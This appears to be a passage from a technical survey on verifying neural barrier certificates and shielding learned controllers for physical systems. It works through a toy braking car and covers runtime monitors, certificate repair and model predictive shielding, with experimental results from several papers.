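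Regions can grow very quickly with the horizon. Suppose a spacecraft has three position variables and three velocity variables, and its thrusters can produce any acceleration up to some limit. After a time t, each velocity is uncertain by an amount proportional to t and each position by an amount proportional to t². The volume of the set of possible states therefore grows as t³ · t⁶ = t⁹, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 512. The monitor that Henzinger and colleagues built on this argument doesn't use a grid, but it still takes longer and finds more violations as the horizon increases.

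The count for a single trace doesn't carry over to the set of all reachable states either. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the states visited on one run fill a negligible part of a high-dimensional space, but the same is true of a curve in a plane. If the initial states form a solid region, the reachable states usually do too. A reachable set half as wide as the cube in each of six directions still needs about 5^6 = 15,625 points. That is 64 times fewer than the cube needs, a useful saving, but over 1,500 times more than the trace needs.

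### A candidate that is right up to speed 3

The saving is also worth less if the check misses what a shield depends on. Suppose someone has only ever tested the car at speeds up to 3 and wants a simple formula for the safe distance. The smallest safe distances at speeds 2 and 3 are 1 and 3, and a straight line through them gives the candidate

K = {(d, v) : d ≥ 0 and d ≥ 2v - 3}

It matches I exactly at low speeds:

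| Speed v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance required by I | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Distance required by K | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Of the 55 states considered earlier, only (5, 4) is in K but not in I. A verifier that checked all of K would find this flaw, because braking from (5, 4) leads to (2, 3), which is outside K.

Suppose a shield uses K, with braking as β. If the car starts at rest and the policy never proposes a speed above 3, the shield keeps the car safe, because K and I are the same at those speeds. Checking K at every visited state would find nothing wrong, no matter how many runs were made. Henzinger and colleagues also observed in their tests that an incorrect certificate may be good enough on part of the state space.

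Then someone retrains the policy, and at (9, 3) it proposes to accelerate. The next state would be (5, 4), which is in K because 5 = 2·4 - 3, so the shield accepts. On the following step every action leads out of K. The shield calls on the backup controller, and the car goes

(5, 4), (2, 3), (0, 2), (-1, 1)

and hits the wall while braking as hard as it can. A monitor that checked at each visited state whether braking would keep the car in K would have approved (9, 3), since braking there leads to (7, 2). It would have discovered the flaw at (5, 4), one step too late.

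The conditions hold in the region where the speed is at most 3, but nothing keeps the car in that region, so the shield has to refuse any action that leads to a speed above 3. Braking never increases the speed, so K with this limit is an inductive invariant of the braking controller, and the usual proof applies. The limit makes the car slower, as the earlier limit of 2 did.

### What is membership worth?

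Suppose a set S contains no unsafe states, and a monitor confirms at every step that the current state is in S. This shows that the system isn't in an unsafe state now, which the monitor could have checked directly by measuring the distance to the wall. If S contains every state that isn't unsafe, the two checks are identical. Checking membership in S adds something only if some available controller can keep the system safe starting from any state in S.

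I has this property, but K does not, because K contains (5, 4), which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) would call an "inevitable collision state". Neither a plain safety check nor a check for membership in K can distinguish (5, 4) from a state that leaves enough time to avoid a collision.

An experiment on sampled runs shows how little a certificate may add when the only question is whether runs are safe. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, trained a neural barrier function on 1,000 runs of a system with two variables, each 100 steps long. They bounded the probability that a new run would violate the certificate's conditions, and therefore also the probability that it would be unsafe. They compared this with simply looking at whether any of the runs had entered the unsafe set. None had, so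 with confidence 1 - 10^(-5) the probability ε of an unsafe run is at most the solution of

(1 - ε)^1000 = 10^(-5)

which is about 0.011. This took 6 seconds. The certificate gave a weaker bound, 0.044 on average, after about 7,490 seconds. When Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe set so that some runs failed, the direct bound was 0.038 and the certificate's was 0.387, while the observed failure rate was 0.013. They argue that a certificate is still useful in its own right and could help in designing controllers. That seems fair, but such a use requires the certificate to hold in places where the sampled runs didn't go.

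Violations on the trace are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues tested a learned policy for a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The drone stayed out of the unsafe set 93.99% of the time, but its barrier function satisfied the step condition only 45.38% of the time, so most violations happened while the drone was not in an unsafe state. Retraining on the states where the monitor found a violation still raised the safe share to 99.13%, compared with 96.61% after retraining only on runs that reached an unsafe state. Yu and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that the repaired policy is correct.

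### The backup controller's path

A shield intervenes by taking the system somewhere the learned policy would not have gone. Suppose engineers have verified β only at the car's 14 reachable states, and the shield brakes at (7, 2). The car moves to (6, 1) and then stops at (6, 0). Neither state is among the 14, so the proof no longer covers the car just when the car depends on β.

The braking paths from all 14 states add nine new states, for a total of 23. If the shield can return control to the learned policy and take it back at any time, the car can also reach (7, 1) and (7, 0), which makes 25. That is still fewer than the 45 states in I, so restricting the proof saves work here. But the region has to be closed under both controllers, so the 14 states that π visits on its own are not enough.

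Checking only the first step of the backup controller's path isn't enough either. Suppose the car is at (14, 4) and the policy wants to accelerate to (9, 5). That state is in K, which requires a distance of 7 at speed 5. Braking from there leads to (5, 4), which is also in K. The step condition for β holds at both (14, 4) and (9, 5), but a car at (9, 5) cannot stop in time because it needs 10 units. The condition fails at (5, 4), which the car has not visited and will enter only by braking. To detect this in time, the shield must follow the braking path from (9, 5) until the car stops or enters an already verified set, such as the part of K with speeds up to 3. Here two steps are enough to reveal the failure, because the second leads to (2, 3), which is outside K because K requires a distance of 3 at that speed.

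Designers of quite different systems have arrived at the same requirement. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) states that if the backup plan is to brake, the horizon must be longer than the time needed to stop under maximum braking. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) considers a system that tells pilots to climb or descend. It treats following an advisory for a limited time as safe if a later advisory can then keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe a road-vehicle motion planner that follows its intended trajectory only while a second trajectory, branching off from it, leads to states where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely.

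This requirement makes the lookahead longer, which takes a lot of computation if the region has to allow for every action the learned policy might take. Checking the path of a known backup controller takes much less. With an exact model and no disturbances, that path is a single curve that a program can simulate from the proposed next state, so the count of L/c points per unit of length applies here.

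## How can a certificate be checked while the system runs?

A shield can simulate the backup controller's path because it has that controller's program. Henzinger and colleagues designed their monitor for a harder case, in which the controller driving the system cannot be inspected. The monitor has only a model of the physics and limits on the possible actions, such as an engine's maximum thrust, so it must check the certificate against everything the system might do in the next few seconds.

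At regular intervals, it goes through four steps:

1. It reads the current state.
2. It computes a lookahead region, which contains every state the system could enter within a fixed time.
3. It runs a verifier to test whether the certificate's conditions hold at every state in that region.
4. If the test fails, it issues a warning, which can trigger a fail-safe such as emergency braking.

Step 2 can use any tool that includes every state the system could enter, and step 3 can use any verifier that answers correctly for a given region. The static verifiers described earlier could be used for step 3, where they only have to cover a small part of the state space. After one failed check, the monitor treats the certificate as violated for the rest of the run, even if later checks succeed.

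### Getting the warning out in time

Let ε be the time between two readings of the state and h the warning time that the fail-safe needs. (In this section h is a time, not a barrier function.) Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound, meaning that if its verdict at time t is positive, the certificate's conditions hold along the actual run from the start until t + h. Soundness requires each check to cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε.

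The extra 2ε accounts for the time a check takes. A check that starts at time t may not finish until t + ε, and the next may not finish until t + 2ε. Until then, the system relies on the check from time t. That check must look ahead to t + 2ε + h to leave h seconds of warning just before the next one finishes.

Suppose the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 2 seconds. Each check then covers 2.2 seconds:

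| State read at (s) | Result ready by (s) | Check covers the run until (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

If the second check fails, the warning arrives no later than 0.2 seconds. The first check covers the run until 2.2 seconds, so the fail-safe has its full 2 seconds.

No result is available during the first 0.1 seconds, so the proof assumes that someone has already verified the first ε + h seconds, or 2.1 seconds in this example. This is easy to arrange if the machine can wait at its starting point until the first check is done.

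If a check takes longer than ε, Henzinger and colleagues suggest running several in parallel and extending the lookahead to cover the delay. If checks take up to 0.35 seconds, the lookahead would have to be 0.35 + 0.1 + 2 = 2.45 seconds, and up to four checks would run at once. A longer lookahead also means a larger region to verify, so this only works if verification time doesn't grow too quickly with the lookahead.

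### Following the boundary of a neural barrier

The researchers then built a version for barrier functions that are ReLU networks. The barrier function B is positive inside the supposedly invariant set and negative on the unsafe states. As in the static methods, the network divides the state space into flat-sided regions, and B is linear in each one. Each region corresponds to an activation pattern, which lists the neurons that pass on their input and those that output zero.

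The monitor starts with the current state and repeatedly adds every state that the system could enter in one more control step under any permitted action. The resulting set, called a cone, widens with time. If the cone reaches the end of the horizon without including an unsafe state, no permitted action can cause an accident in that time, so the check ends without needing the certificate.

If the cone touches an unsafe state, the certificate has to show that the system won't reach it. The monitor looks for the boundary B = 0 between the current state and the unsafe one, then follows it from region to region, much like the static method by Ren and colleagues. It checks the barrier conditions in each region before moving on to the neighbors, whose activation patterns differ in exactly one neuron. It sets aside neighbors outside the cone until the cone grows to include them. Within each region,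 these tests reduce to linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly.

This version therefore checks less than the general scheme does. It can miss a flaw that the certificate has in the lookahead region if no unsafe state is within reach. The missed flaw does not affect safety during the horizon, but a run without warnings is only weak evidence that the certificate is valid.

A more serious difficulty is that B must not fall on the boundary, and whether it does depends on the policy's action there, which the monitor can't compute. A verifier could require that no permitted action makes B fall, but few useful certificates would pass, because the permitted actions usually include full thrust towards danger. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) requires only that some permitted action keeps B from falling. This proves control invariance but doesn't guarantee that the policy chooses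 such an action, so the paper pairs the certificate with a filter that replaces the policy's action with the closest one that satisfies the barrier conditions.

### A satellite approaching another

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a satellite that approaches another satellite and must stay within a region in its line of sight. The state consists of three relative positions and three relative velocities, and the controller sets the thrust along each axis every 0.1 seconds. The researchers ran 323 simulations from random starting states, with lookaheads of up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

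For comparison, they tried to verify the same certificates before deployment with SEEV, a tool by Zhang and colleagues. SEEV also searches the boundary region by region. It tries quick sufficient tests first and solves harder problems only where those fail.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Time with SEEV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 50 s | valid |
| 4 | 8 | 253 s | valid |
| 8 | 16 | over 2 hours | none |
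| 16 | 16 | 6 s | invalid |

The monitor raised no warnings for the two valid certificates. For the other two, the number of runs with a warning depended heavily on the lookahead:

| Lookahead | Runs without a warning, either network | Runs flagged, 8 layers | Runs flagged, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps (4 s) | 318 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 steps (8 s) | 292 | 26 | 31 |
| 120 steps (12 s) | 255 | 63 | 68 |
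| 160 steps (16 s) | 199 | 113 | 124 |
| 200 steps (20 s) | 142 | 164 | 181 |

The result for the 8-layer network is the best evidence that the monitor is useful. Two hours of static verification did not determine whether the certificate was valid, but the monitor found violations using a few milliseconds of computation per step. The monitor was less useful for the 16-layer network because SEEV had already found the certificate invalid in six seconds, so an engineer could have rejected it before launch.

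It is odd that the number of runs without a warning is the same for both networks at every horizon. The likeliest explanation is that in these runs the cone never touched an unsafe state, so the monitor never consulted either certificate. If so, it flagged every single run in which it consulted the 16-layer one. (For the 8-layer network, the counts at longer horizons fall 5 to 17 short of 323, and the paper doesn't account for the missing runs.)

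The two-hour timeout depends on how the certificate was trained as well as on the six dimensions. Zhang and colleagues verified certificates for a similar rendezvous problem, with networks of the two smaller sizes, in 9.8 and 60.1 seconds. Their verification time depends strongly on how many activation regions the boundary passes through, so they added a term to the training loss that favors similar activation patterns along the boundary. For the network with four layers of eight neurons, this cut the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627, and the certificate still covered the same share of the safe states. They also verified a network with four layers of 16 neurons on an eight-variable system in 22 seconds, where an earlier exact method had not finished after more than three hours.

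SEEV only works for ReLU networks. Vertovec and colleagues have since verified barrier functions with other kinds of neurons, though on systems with at most four variables. An engineer who can still choose how to train the certificate should probably try to make it verifiable before resorting to a monitor.

### How fast is fast enough?

The monitor's average computing time stayed below 16 milliseconds per step for every network and horizon, well within the 100 milliseconds available. For the 16-layer network, the average rose from 3.1 to 4.4 milliseconds in runs without a warning as the horizon grew from 40 to 200 steps. In runs with a warning, it was between 5.7 and 10.4 milliseconds.

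These figures are encouraging, but the theorem requires every check to finish on time, and an average can hide a few slow ones. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that a prediction that misses its sampling period compromises safety verification at runtime. Slow checks are also likely to come when a late result would do the most damage. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the monitor may have to verify a large number of activation regions when the system is near the boundary of its certified set.

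### What a warning means

A warning means the certificate's conditions fail somewhere in the lookahead region. The system may never go there, and even if it does, it may not crash.

With the flawed candidate K for the car, a warning can prevent a crash or stop the car unnecessarily, depending on the policy. K matches the true safe set up to speed 3 but wrongly includes (5, 4), from which the car can't stop in time. Suppose the car is at (9, 3) and the monitor looks one step ahead. The car could move to (7, 2), (6, 3) or (5, 4). Braking from (5, 4) leads out of K, so the monitor issues a warning. If the policy was about to accelerate, the warning prevents a crash, because the car can still brake safely from (9, 3). But the learned policy from the earlier sections would coast to (6, 3) and (3, 3), then brake and stop just in time, so the warning stops the car when it was in no danger.

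The same effect explains why the number of flagged satellite runs grew from 5 to 181. A longer lookahead gives the fail-safe more time, but the cone also includes more states that the satellite will never visit. With a 20-second lookahead, the monitor would have interrupted 56% of the runs with the 16-layer certificate. Henzinger and colleagues don't report how many of those runs would have ended in an unsafe state, so the number of necessary interruptions is unknown.

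*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, by Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), presents a monitor that accumulates statistical evidence as the system runs. In one test, they added a disturbance that made a valid certificate invalid. The alarm went off in 47% of a million runs, but none of the runs became unsafe. The alarms correctly signaled that the certificate was invalid, but stopping the system would not have prevented any safety violations in these runs.

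### The missing backup controller

The monitor only issues a warning. It does not supply a backup controller, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a fail-safe will work from the state the system is in when the warning arrives.

The protection that the last successful check gives the fail-safe depends on why the check succeeded. If the cone stayed clear of all unsafe states, no permitted action, including the fail-safe's, can cause an accident before the end of the horizon. If the cone touched an unsafe state and the check succeeded because of the certificate, the check does not guarantee this for the fail-safe, because the certificate's conditions concern the learned policy's actions and the fail-safe will take different ones. In either case, before the horizon ends, the fail-safe must reach a state where it can remain safe.

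The real car from the discussion of barrier functions drives at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 seconds to stop. With h = 2, it would still be moving at 10 metres per second when the guarantee ended. With h = 4 and a reading every 0.1 seconds, each check has to cover 4.2 seconds. If the car can also accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it could travel 128 metres in that time, so the cone touches any wall within that distance.

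But the car needs only 40 metres to stop. Without a valid certificate, the monitor could stop the car whenever the cone touched the wall, but those stops would be unnecessary while the wall was between 40 and 128 metres away. The certificate's main contribution is to prevent them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes such premature fallbacks as a general drawback of checking reachable sets at runtime, because they limit how much the system can use its better controller.

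Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving its certified set, which they consider a basic problem of runtime monitoring. Their only case study uses a linearised model of orbital motion. The framework also covers nonlinear systems in principle, but these require suitable and sufficiently fast tools for both the lookahead region and the verification. They present the monitor as a complement to static verification, and suggest also using it during testing to collect counterexamples for retraining.

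### Retraining on violations

Yu and colleagues had already built such a training loop. They assume unknown dynamics and no backup controller, so their monitor can't compute a lookahead region or prevent a crash. It mainly serves to collect states for improving a learned policy and its barrier function.

Both are neural networks. The training loss has one term for each barrier condition, as in the method by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, but here each term is an average over sampled states, so a loss of zero does not prove that the conditions hold at every state.

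The monitor runs the system many times and saves every state it observes that is unsafe or violates one of these conditions. The learner then retrains both networks on the saved states.

A second version of the monitor is designed to save states before a violation occurs. Assuming a maximum acceleration, it estimates the shortest time in which the system could reach an unsafe state or violate a barrier condition, and saves the state if that time is below a chosen threshold. The estimate comes from an approximate search, so unlike the lookahead region, it doesn't rule out an earlier violation.

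The main test was the delivery drone among 1,024 others. The researchers monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks and measured the results over 50 further runs:

| Source of new training data | Violations found | Time not in an unsafe state | Time with step condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Observed certificate violations | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
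| Predicted violations, strictest setting | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |
| Predicted violations, loosest setting | 1,000 | 99.09% | 91.67% |

In a two-minute run, the original drone spent about 7 seconds in an unsafe state. Retraining on certificate violations reduced this to about 1 second, while retraining on unsafe states alone reduced it only to about 4 seconds, even though it used more examples. A plausible reason is that certificate violations often occur before a collision, when a different action would still help. The number of examples seems to matter much less, since 146 predicted violations worked almost as well as 1,000.

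In a second test, a ship sailing among 32 others already had a policy that was safe nearly all the time, but its barrier function often violated the conditions a barrier function must meet. The researchers kept the policy and retrained only the barrier function, first on data from 15,000 runs and then on another 20,000. This left far fewer violations but is still not a proof.

Yu and colleagues warn that retraining could in principle make a policy worse, although they never observed this. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

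On one benchmark, Cao and colleagues started with a much worse policy, under which 42.88% of runs became unsafe. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.69%, so about half of the unsafe runs got no alarm in time. Retraining the policy and the barrier on the collected runs reduced the unsafe share to 0.04%. They measured this from the same starting states as before, so the improvement may be smaller from new ones.

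They also tested a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained network, with faults such as rotated motion commands. Stopping the arm at the alarm cut the share of unsafe runs from 46% to 11%, but the arm completed only 6% of its tasks. After the researchers used the collected data to correct the policy's actions, unsafe runs fell below 1% and task completion rose to 56%.

### Repairing a certificate and proving it again

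Retraining can end in a proof if the dynamics are known and a verifier checks the result. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that encounter a new obstacle after deployment. The old certificate doesn't count the obstacle as unsafe, and the old policy may steer the system into it.

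Their method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the policy and the certificate unchanged everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries to adapt an existing certificate by changing only the last layer of the network. The barrier conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so the method can use a linear program to search for suitable values. The program checks the conditions at grid points, with enough margin to cover the states in between. If no suitable weights exist, the method also adjusts the policy inside the box, and if that fails, it trains a new policy and certificate there.

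Even if the certificate for each region is valid, the system could become unsafe when it crosses from one region into the other. B is at most 0 on the safe side. The method computes bounds on B over all possible crossings and requires that the value of B after a crossing be at most λ times its value before, where λ lies between 0 and 1. A run that starts with B ≤ 0 then keeps B ≤ 0 in both regions and never enters an unsafe state.

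Lv and colleagues tested this on four control tasks, each with five new obstacles, and the repair succeeded every time. On one task, the repair took 68 seconds for the first obstacle and about 14 for each of the next two. Retraining everything took 1,516 seconds for the first obstacle and exceeded the two-hour limit for the others. Repair took longer on a pendulum, at 932 seconds for the first obstacle and about 85 for each of the next two. The repaired policies earned 16% less reward on average than the original ones.

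A repair can also take less computation than a shield if the obstacle is permanent. In 200 runs past three obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds in total. A shield took 573 seconds and intervened 1,354 times, because it had to deal with the same obstacles on every run.

The repair is sensitive to the size of the box. In both the pendulum task and a task where a car has to climb a hill, shrinking the box to 60% of its normal size made the repair fail, probably because the policy had too little room to get around the obstacle. Enlarging it to 140% forced the method to train new networks, which took 403 seconds for the car and 863 for the pendulum. The grid inside the box grows exponentially with the number of variables, so these timings don't show that the method would work for a six-dimensional satellite.

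Repair takes between 14 seconds and 15 minutes, which is much faster than retraining but far too slow for a machine already heading for the obstacle. The machine needs a safe way to stop or wait until the new proof is ready, but the repair method doesn't provide one.

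## Can the shield prove recovery from each visited state instead?

A machine that always has a safe way to stop can use it whenever a proof is missing or a warning arrives. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) builds a shield on this idea. The shields described so far store a large invariant and test whether the next state is in it. Model predictive shielding stores only a small verified set, such as the states in which a robot stands still. Before each action, it simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still reach that set after the action.

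### A plan that is always ready

Let V be the verified set. It contains no unsafe states, and the backup controller β never leaves it. At each state x, the shield goes through three steps:

1. It predicts the state x' = f(x, π(x)) to which the learned policy's action would lead.
2. It simulates β from x' for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation enters V without passing through an unsafe state, the shield carries out π(x). Otherwise it carries out β(x).

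A state is recoverable if the simulation succeeds from it. Suppose the current state x is recoverable. If the shield carries out π(x), the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If it carries out β(x) and x is in V, the system stays in V, where every state is recoverable in zero steps. If it carries out β(x) and x is outside V, the system moves one step along a path that safely reaches V within N steps, so at most N-1 steps remain. The next state is recoverable in every case. Recoverable states are safe, so a system that starts in one stays safe forever, although the shield simulates only a limited number of steps ahead.

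The same argument applies if the computer is too slow to finish the simulation before an action is due. The shield can then carry out β(x), because an earlier check has already shown that this is safe.

The recoverable states form an invariant. Let C_0 = V, and let

C_{k+1} = C_k ∪ {x ∉ U : f(x, β(x)) ∈ C_k}

Then C_N contains exactly the recoverable states. It excludes the unsafe states, and the system never leaves it while following β, so it is a control invariant set. The shield only has to decide whether one particular state belongs to C_N, which it can do by simulating a single path from that state. It does not need an explicit description of every state from which β leads to V, which would be infeasible to produce in high dimensions.

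For the car, V can be the set of states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0, which needs almost no proof. A braking car at speed v stops after v steps, so

C_N = {(d, v) : d ≥ v(v-1)/2 and v ≤ N}

This is the largest invariant I with a speed limit of N, and the shield enforces it without the stopping-distance formula. A shorter horizon lowers the speed limit, so the car takes longer to arrive. The 100-unit trip to the wall takes 19 steps with N = 10 and 28 with N = 4, because the shield with the shorter horizon can't confirm that a faster car would stop.

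### Why one step is not enough

A shield can be unsafe if it simulates only one step of braking and tests the result against a larger set that nobody has fully verified. With the candidate K, which is wrong above speed 3, such a shield would let the car accelerate from (14, 4) to (9, 5) and crash, as in the earlier example.

A full braking simulation doesn't use K, so the flaw in K can't mislead it:

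| Current state | After accelerating | Simulated braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 4) | (10, 5) | (6, 4), (3, 3), (1, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0) | accept |
| (14, 4) | (9, 5) | (5, 4), (2, 3), (0, 2), (-1, 1) | refuse |

K can still save time, because the part of it with speeds up to 3 is correct and can serve as V. The first simulation then ends at (3, 3), after two steps instead of five. In general, a larger verified set allows a shorter simulation, so engineers can choose how much to prove in advance and how much to compute on the road.

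The shield blocks acceleration at (14, 4) and brakes to (11, 3) instead. Coasting to (10, 4) would also have been safe, but model predictive shielding can only use π's action or β's.

### A backup that nobody has to verify

Bastani builds β from two controllers. One is a simple linear controller that holds the robot near an equilibrium, a state in which it can remain at rest. The sum-of-squares method finds a region V around the equilibrium that the robot never leaves under this controller. The other controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to bring the robot back to V.

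Nobody has to verify the recovery network, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. If the network is bad at recovering, fewer states are recoverable and the shield intervenes more often, but the induction still holds. This is an advantage over the 2019 shields by Zhu and colleagues, whose backup controllers had to be simple enough for a solver to analyze over a large region.

Bastani tested the method on a cart-pole, which has four state variables. The cart had to move right at a target speed while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians of upright, and the shield simulated up to 100 recovery steps. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe without the shield and earned more reward than with it. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. A shield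 without the recovery network was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave V.

The theorem assumes exact, deterministic dynamics. To compute V for the cart-pole, Bastani replaced the true dynamics with a polynomial approximation, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiment. Bastani expects the approximation to be accurate enough in practice.

### Leaving out the verified set

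*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) does not use V. It simulates a backup controller for a fixed time T and records the largest value of a danger measure along the path. This value is positive if the path becomes unsafe. As a function of the starting state, it is called a policy control barrier function, B. With an unlimited horizon, B is a valid barrier function for any backup controller, because the largest danger value still to come cannot increase while the system follows the backup.

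Their shield picks the action closest to the learned policy's that satisfies

dB/dt ≤ -α(B)

It can therefore make a small correction where model predictive shielding would switch completely to the backup. This requires the control input to enter the dynamics linearly.

With a finite horizon, B is guaranteed to be valid only if the worst moment on every path that the shield accepts falls within the horizon. On the car, a two-step braking simulation from (9, 5) reaches (5, 4) and (2, 3), both still on the road, but the car crashes two steps later. If the simulation runs until the car stops, nothing worse can follow. A long enough horizon therefore serves the same purpose as V, but someone has to know how long is enough. When Knoedler and colleagues tried a horizon of 5 seconds on a simulated segway, the shield accepted states from which the segway later failed. A horizon of 10 seconds gave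 almost the same safe region as 30 seconds.

Using B in an inequality also requires its gradient, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a car brakes at 1 metre per second squared and the simulation records its position once per second. The stopping distance from speed v is v²/2, so its slope at 1.4 metres per second is 1.4. But the furthest recorded position comes after 1 second, which gives a slope of 1. At 1.6 metres per second, it comes after 2 seconds, and the slope jumps to 2. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the recorded points and use its maximum, which removes the error in this example and greatly reduces it in others.

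To allow for disturbances, they simulate the backup under many random disturbance sequences and use the worst result. This protects only against the sampled sequences, so it doesn't guarantee safety under every disturbance within the permitted limits. On a simulated one-fifth-scale racing car with random noise, the crash rate was 80% without a shield, 12% with the basic version and 9% with the version that samples disturbances. It was 15% with a conventional hand-built barrier function, so most of the improvement came from having any filter at all. The paper reports collisions and crashes but not lap times, so it is unclear how much the shield slows the car.

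The sampling mattered more on a real quadcopter flying past an obstacle. The researchers used a very simple model of its motion and treated the model's errors as disturbances. With the same settings on six planned flights, the basic version collided every time and the sampling version never did.

### Recovery when the outcome is uncertain

All these simulations need a model of the dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield that learns the model while the system runs. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Simulating the backup produces a series of ellipsoids, one per step, that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield lets the learned policy act if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last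 one lies in V.

The formulas work only if the backup is linear, and the engineer must supply both the backup and a valid V before learning begins. This is a considerable assumption for a system with unknown dynamics, because someone must already understand the system well near its equilibrium.

The guarantee is probabilistic. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the total risk over 200 steps is at most 200/10,000, or 2%. (The paper also gives 1 in 100,000 per step, but its reported bounds match 1 in 10,000.) The guarantee assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct and that the predicted states follow a normal distribution.

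Two problems cast doubt on the 2%. Goodall tested the second assumption with 5,000 samples per step. On the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the samples failed a normality test at every step from 12 to 20. The deviations were small, but a risk of 1 in 10,000 depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where small deviations matter most. The ellipsoids are also too small for the stated probability, because the method takes their radius from the one-dimensional normal distribution. In four dimensions, about 0.8% of the probability lies outside an ellipsoid of that radius, not 0.01%. The stated risk is correct for one linear limit at one step, but a recovery path usually has to respect several limits over many steps.

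Even so, in experiments on ten tasks with 2 to 11 state variables, the shielded policies had no violations at the end of training, though there were some early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data. On a task where a car must climb a hill, the method's reward was 91, compared with 85 for model predictive shielding, which used the exact dynamics. On a cart-pole that had to move at a target speed, the method got 31 and model predictive shielding got 43, while a standard learner that only tries to limit violations got 152, with a safety probability of 0.98.

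The task with 11 variables, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, shows the problem with a weak backup. The linear backup could recover only from a small region around the standing position, so the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot collected the reward for staying upright but never hopped.

Simulating many random paths is an alternative to calculating ellipsoids. To show with confidence 1-δ that the risk is at most ε, the backup must succeed in about

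K = log(1/δ) / log(1/(1-ε)) + 1

simulated paths. For a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 99% confidence, that means about 46,000 paths before every action.

If the model has finitely many states, a program can calculate the probabilities exactly, at least for the near future. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues do this in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2021). The earlier Pac-Man shields calculated the risk of each action before the system ran. Online shielding works while the system runs, finding the decisions that could arise soon and calculating the risk of every available action at each one. By the time the system reaches a decision, the shield has determined which actions to block.

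The demonstration used a two-player version of Snake, which requires quick decisions and has too many states for a practical exhaustive table. The amount of computation depends on how many rounds ahead the shield checks, however large the rest of the game is. If each player has three options, one round can lead to 9 situations and four rounds to 6,561. But the method has no backup controller or verified set, so the induction doesn't apply. A snake that is safe for the next few moves may already be trapped, just as Pac-Man could be surrounded beyond the ten-step horizon.

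### Training a better backup

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) addresses the weak backup directly. As in Bastani's method, a linear controller holds the system in a small verified region, and a neural network returns it to that region. The network's training reward is designed to make as many states as possible recoverable. The reward is γ^k if a run reaches V safely after k steps, and 0 if it fails. With γ = 0.99, the reward is 0.90 for reaching V in 10 steps and 0.37 for reaching it in 100, so the network learns to recover quickly as well as safely.

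The researchers then freeze the backup and train the main policy with the shield switched on. For each moment on the simulated backup path, the shield calculates how the policy's current action would change the safety margin at that moment. The margin may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its size, and a similar condition ensures that the path still ends in V. The shield picks the action closest to the policy's that satisfies all these conditions. The backup's own action always satisfies them, so the shield always has at least one action to choose. The calculation is differentiable, so the policy can learn how the shield will alter its actions.

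Their theorem guarantees safety for any policy behind this shield, even if its training failed. It assumes a recoverable starting state and known, deterministic dynamics in which the control input enters linearly. It also assumes that the shield enforces its conditions along the whole backup path, but the program checks them at only finitely many moments. Yun and colleagues argue that frequent enough checks preserve the guarantee under standard smoothness assumptions.

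They tested two tasks in which following the target path exactly would be unsafe. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables has to follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, in a lane that allows only 1.8. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables has to fly a loop of radius 1.5 metres whose top is half a metre above the ceiling. For each task and method, they trained ten policies and ran each 1,000 times:

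| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error (m) | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large penalty for violations, no shield | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| Explicit control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
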